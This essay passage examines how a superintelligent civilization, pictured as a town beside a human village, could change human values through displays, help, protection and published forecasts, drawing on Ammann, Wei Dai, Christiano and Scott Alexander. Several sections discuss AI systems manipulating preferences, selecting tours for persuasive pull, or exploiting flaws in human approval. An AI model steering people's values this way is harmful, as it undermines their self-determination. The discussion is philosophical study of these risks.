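A superintelligent civilization may take something from a neighboring human community even if it never interferes. In "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, discusses the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Machines called Minds run the Culture, and its humans live long, comfortable lives. Yudkowsky objects that these humans are no longer the main characters in their own story, because the Minds can do everything important better than they can.

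The villager might feel this as a teacher. She used to be the one who taught the children to read, and she now knows that the town could teach them faster. She has learned something true, and her work has lost part of its point. Moving to the town would not restore it, because she would matter even less as a teacher there. So her dissatisfaction with the village is not yet a reason to prefer the town.

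How much a person loses when a superintelligent civilization can do her work better depends on what she valued in it. People still play chess, although computers have long beaten the best players. A teacher who enjoys the children's company can keep most of what she valued, but a researcher who wanted to be the first to cure a disease can't.

### Ammann's value change problem

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. An AI system can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by obstructing legitimate ones.

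Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine it for herself and correct its course. She compares three people who come to love jazz. A man suspects there is something in the music that he can't yet hear, and listens for weeks until he can. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third person comes to love it through a recommender system that keeps offering videos about jazz. Ammann thinks the first change is legitimate, the second is not, and the third has features of both.

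Free visits are the least worrying version of the town by this criterion, because the villager can stop at any point. The gifts can meet one half of the criterion but not the other, since she may accept the first treatment entirely by her own decision and still be unable to change course a year later.

One reader of Ammann's posts objected that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might reasonably agree to such a change, and approve of it on full reflection afterwards, even though she couldn't correct its course once it had begun. Ammann accepts that her criterion will rule out some good changes, such as a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. But she doubts that each person has a single fully informed self whose approval could settle the question, and she thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse results. She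 could perhaps allow changes like the bridge crossing by counting an informed decision to begin one as self-determination.

A second objection is that agreeing to a process counts for less when one doesn't know where it leads, and nobody fully knows where a transformative experience will lead. Suppose someone agrees to take an antidepressant that helps most people, and it gives her schizophrenia. She chose to take the pill, but she didn't choose how it changed her.

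Another reader rejected the starting point, arguing that people's fundamental values are exactly the ones they don't want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change is a change in their views about means. That fits the villager's interest in the town's cure, since she always wanted to be well, but it fits her love of mathematics less well. One could say she had always valued curiosity, but one can nearly always find an older value broad enough to cover a new one.

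### How help can hold people back

The second danger in Ammann's account is easier to overlook because it can come from a system that gives people what they asked for. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how measuring a value can narrow it. Teachers at a school that relies on grades pay attention to what grades measure, and may gradually stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. They then have little chance to discover that the grades leave these qualities out.

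Suppose the villager tells the town that she values health, learning and company, and it plans all her visits around those three. The visits go very well, though she may never find something she would have loved but couldn't have named. A less skilled host would sometimes have taken her to the wrong building, where she might have found it by chance. The town could leave parts of her visits unplanned, but it would also have to avoid arranging what she discovers in them.

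Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, worries that things could go wrong even with aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what people want. Machine-learning systems often fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, and he suspects that human values fail in the same way. An aligned system might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could keep up, or produce a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. If it sincerely searched for what the villager would like most, it could find something that triggers her approval without being good for her, much as a program can misclassify an image as a cat.

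Another researcher replied that people can use slow, explicit reasoning to notice when they are out of their depth. Dai answered that careful reasoning and quick intuition are often wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking. He also points out that manipulation has an advantage over defence, because a manipulator can easily check whether the villager now wants to move, while an honest adviser would find it much harder to check whether she came to want it for good reasons. She could protect herself by refusing all contact, but then she would learn nothing from anyone.

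Some people who write about superintelligence fear a slower failure. If the town gives the villagers what they want, and its help also changes what they want, the help and the wants can keep changing each other indefinitely. The villagers might approve one small change in themselves every year. After a century, their descendants could have values that the first villagers would find senseless, although a majority had agreed to every step. Beth's dean could also have changed her in small steps, but here nobody needs to have planned the result.

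The first villagers' horror at their descendants' values would not prove that anything had gone wrong, since people in the past would also have rejected much that later generations value. A superintelligent town could foresee this change in values, warn the villagers and ask which values they wanted to protect. But if the villagers protected too many, they would bind their grandchildren to whatever seemed right at the time.

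### Protecting the village

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wants to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for money and power. Aligned AI could defend the village and earn its living while the villagers took their time deliberating. He expects many people to keep living recognisably human lives and to change slowly, even if the technology for changing quickly exists.

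He admits that persuasion does not fit this plan well. People both learn from and manipulate each other by talking. He considers having groups separate, think things through, and meet again later, but each might then doubt the other's good faith. The village would have particular reason for doubt, because the town could have spent the time getting better at persuasion.

Protection also removes a check on mistakes. If the town cured every villager who fell ill, the village could believe a false theory of disease for centuries without suffering for it. Dai thinks many protected communities might go wrong permanently. In a comment on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano replies that he sees little empirical support for widespread backsliding of this kind. Neither has much evidence, since no human community has ever had that kind of protection.

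In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines a system that would protect communities while letting individuals leave. A wizard discovers a chain of islands on which any group can found a community with its own rules. Each community decides how much information it receives from the others, so nobody may send television to a community that wants to live without it. A central government keeps the peace, gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out, and punishes communities that try to stop them. The government also requires every child to attend a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

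Under these rules the village could refuse the town's displays, but it could not raise children who had never heard of the town. That seems better than either isolating the village completely or letting the town advertise without limit. The free ticket doesn't remove every obstacle to leaving, since a girl who takes it may still lose her family.

The class is the weak point because whoever writes the syllabus could influence the children's choices, even though Alexander wants it to give them a basic view of the world without brainwashing them. He specifies that the list of communities always begins with the capital, and experiments by Carney and Banaji suggest that this order could sway some children. A teacher who didn't know this might put the capital first in good faith, but a superintelligent teacher would know how many children would choose the capital because it was listed first.

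### The problem of foreseen influence

Suppose a superintelligent town can forecast how likely a villager from the human community beside it is to want to move there within a year, depending on what it shows her. The probability is 20 percent if she sees an ordinary street, 40 percent if she sees the school, and 70 percent if she sees the hospital. If the town builds a wall so that she sees nothing, it is 5 percent. Whatever the town does, it knowingly chooses one of these probabilities, so hiding is no more neutral than showing her the hospital. Unlike a human guide, the town can't say that it had no idea what effect its choice would have.

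One reply is that foreseeing an effect is different from selecting for it. The test is how the town would behave if its forecasts changed. Suppose it takes her to the hospital, then learns that hospitals put visitors off while ordinary streets attract them. The town was selecting for her wish to move if it would now switch to the street, but it only foresaw that wish if it would still take her to the hospital because she had asked about her lungs.

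A co-author of the recommender simulation, commenting on Ammann's post about illegitimate change, similarly distinguishes accidental side effects from incentivized influence, such as that of a recommender trained for long-run clicks. The commenter adds that such an incentive can arise even when the designers mean well, since nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate.

But if selecting and foreseeing lead to the same tour, the villager sees the same things and thinks the same thoughts either way. It is then hard to see how the town's reasons could make her preference less her own. Those reasons bear more directly on whether the town has interfered with her.

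Selection can still affect authenticity, because it affects which tour she is likely to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tour's pull on her is the sum of two scores from 0 to 10. One score measures how good a reason the tour gives her to move. The other measures the effect of accidents, such as the music, the weather or a guide who looks like her sister. If the scores are independent and evenly spread, a random tour averages 5 on each. The strongest of 1,000 tours will almost certainly score above 9 on both. The town gives her better reasons to move by selecting for pull, but it also nearly doubles the effect of the accidents. If it selected only for good reasons, the accident score would still average about 5. It could also choose the tour that best taught her the case for each life, which would use its forecasts without aiming at either answer.

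The town may need to give a warning even about an effect that it foresees but does not intend, for example if it knows that its mathematics class leaves one pupil in ten unable to enjoy her family's company.

The test also needs to cover the town's choice of rules for its tours. The town might adopt the rule that visitors see whatever they ask to see, because it forecasts that this rule will win more converts than any other. Its guides would then pass the test on every tour, since they would follow the rule whatever the forecast for that tour. Applying the test to the rule itself means asking whether the town would have kept the rule if it had won fewer converts.

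Selection can happen even if nobody in the town intends it. In her reply to the comment, Ammann says that whether an influence is incentivized depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. She has in mind an economy that relies heavily on advanced AI, in which no single program does all the steering. If ten towns each run open days in their own way, the towns that attract more villagers grow and others copy them, while the rest close. After several rounds, the surviving open days will be good at making people want to move, even if every guide simply showed visitors what she liked best.

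The same questions apply if the town hides. If it stays out of sight because the villagers asked it to, it is respecting their decision, though they can make that request only if they know roughly what they are refusing. A town that hides to keep the villagers content is selecting their preferences, just as it would be if it chose displays to attract them.

Philosophers of science face a milder form of this problem, because publishing a prediction can change what people do. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) examines four strategies for preventing illegitimate influence in such cases and finds none satisfactory by itself. *Performative Power in Science* argues that it matters more how the power to influence people is distributed, and that influence is not a problem in itself. That suggests letting others show the villager the town as well, including people who moved there and came back. This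 would help less than it does among scientists, since the town could persuade her far better than these other guides could, but the town would no longer decide alone what she saw.

The town could also publish its forecasts, allowing for their effect on what people do. Suppose the villager would have a 77 percent chance of wanting to move after a hospital tour if she heard no forecast, and that hearing one lowers the chance by a tenth of the number announced. If the town announces 70 percent, the chance falls by 7 points to 70 percent, so the forecast is accurate and she can consider it before deciding whether to take the tour. But if people tend to do what they expect their neighbours to do, several different forecasts might each come true once announced. The town would then be choosing the result again when it chose which forecast to publish, unless it published all of them.
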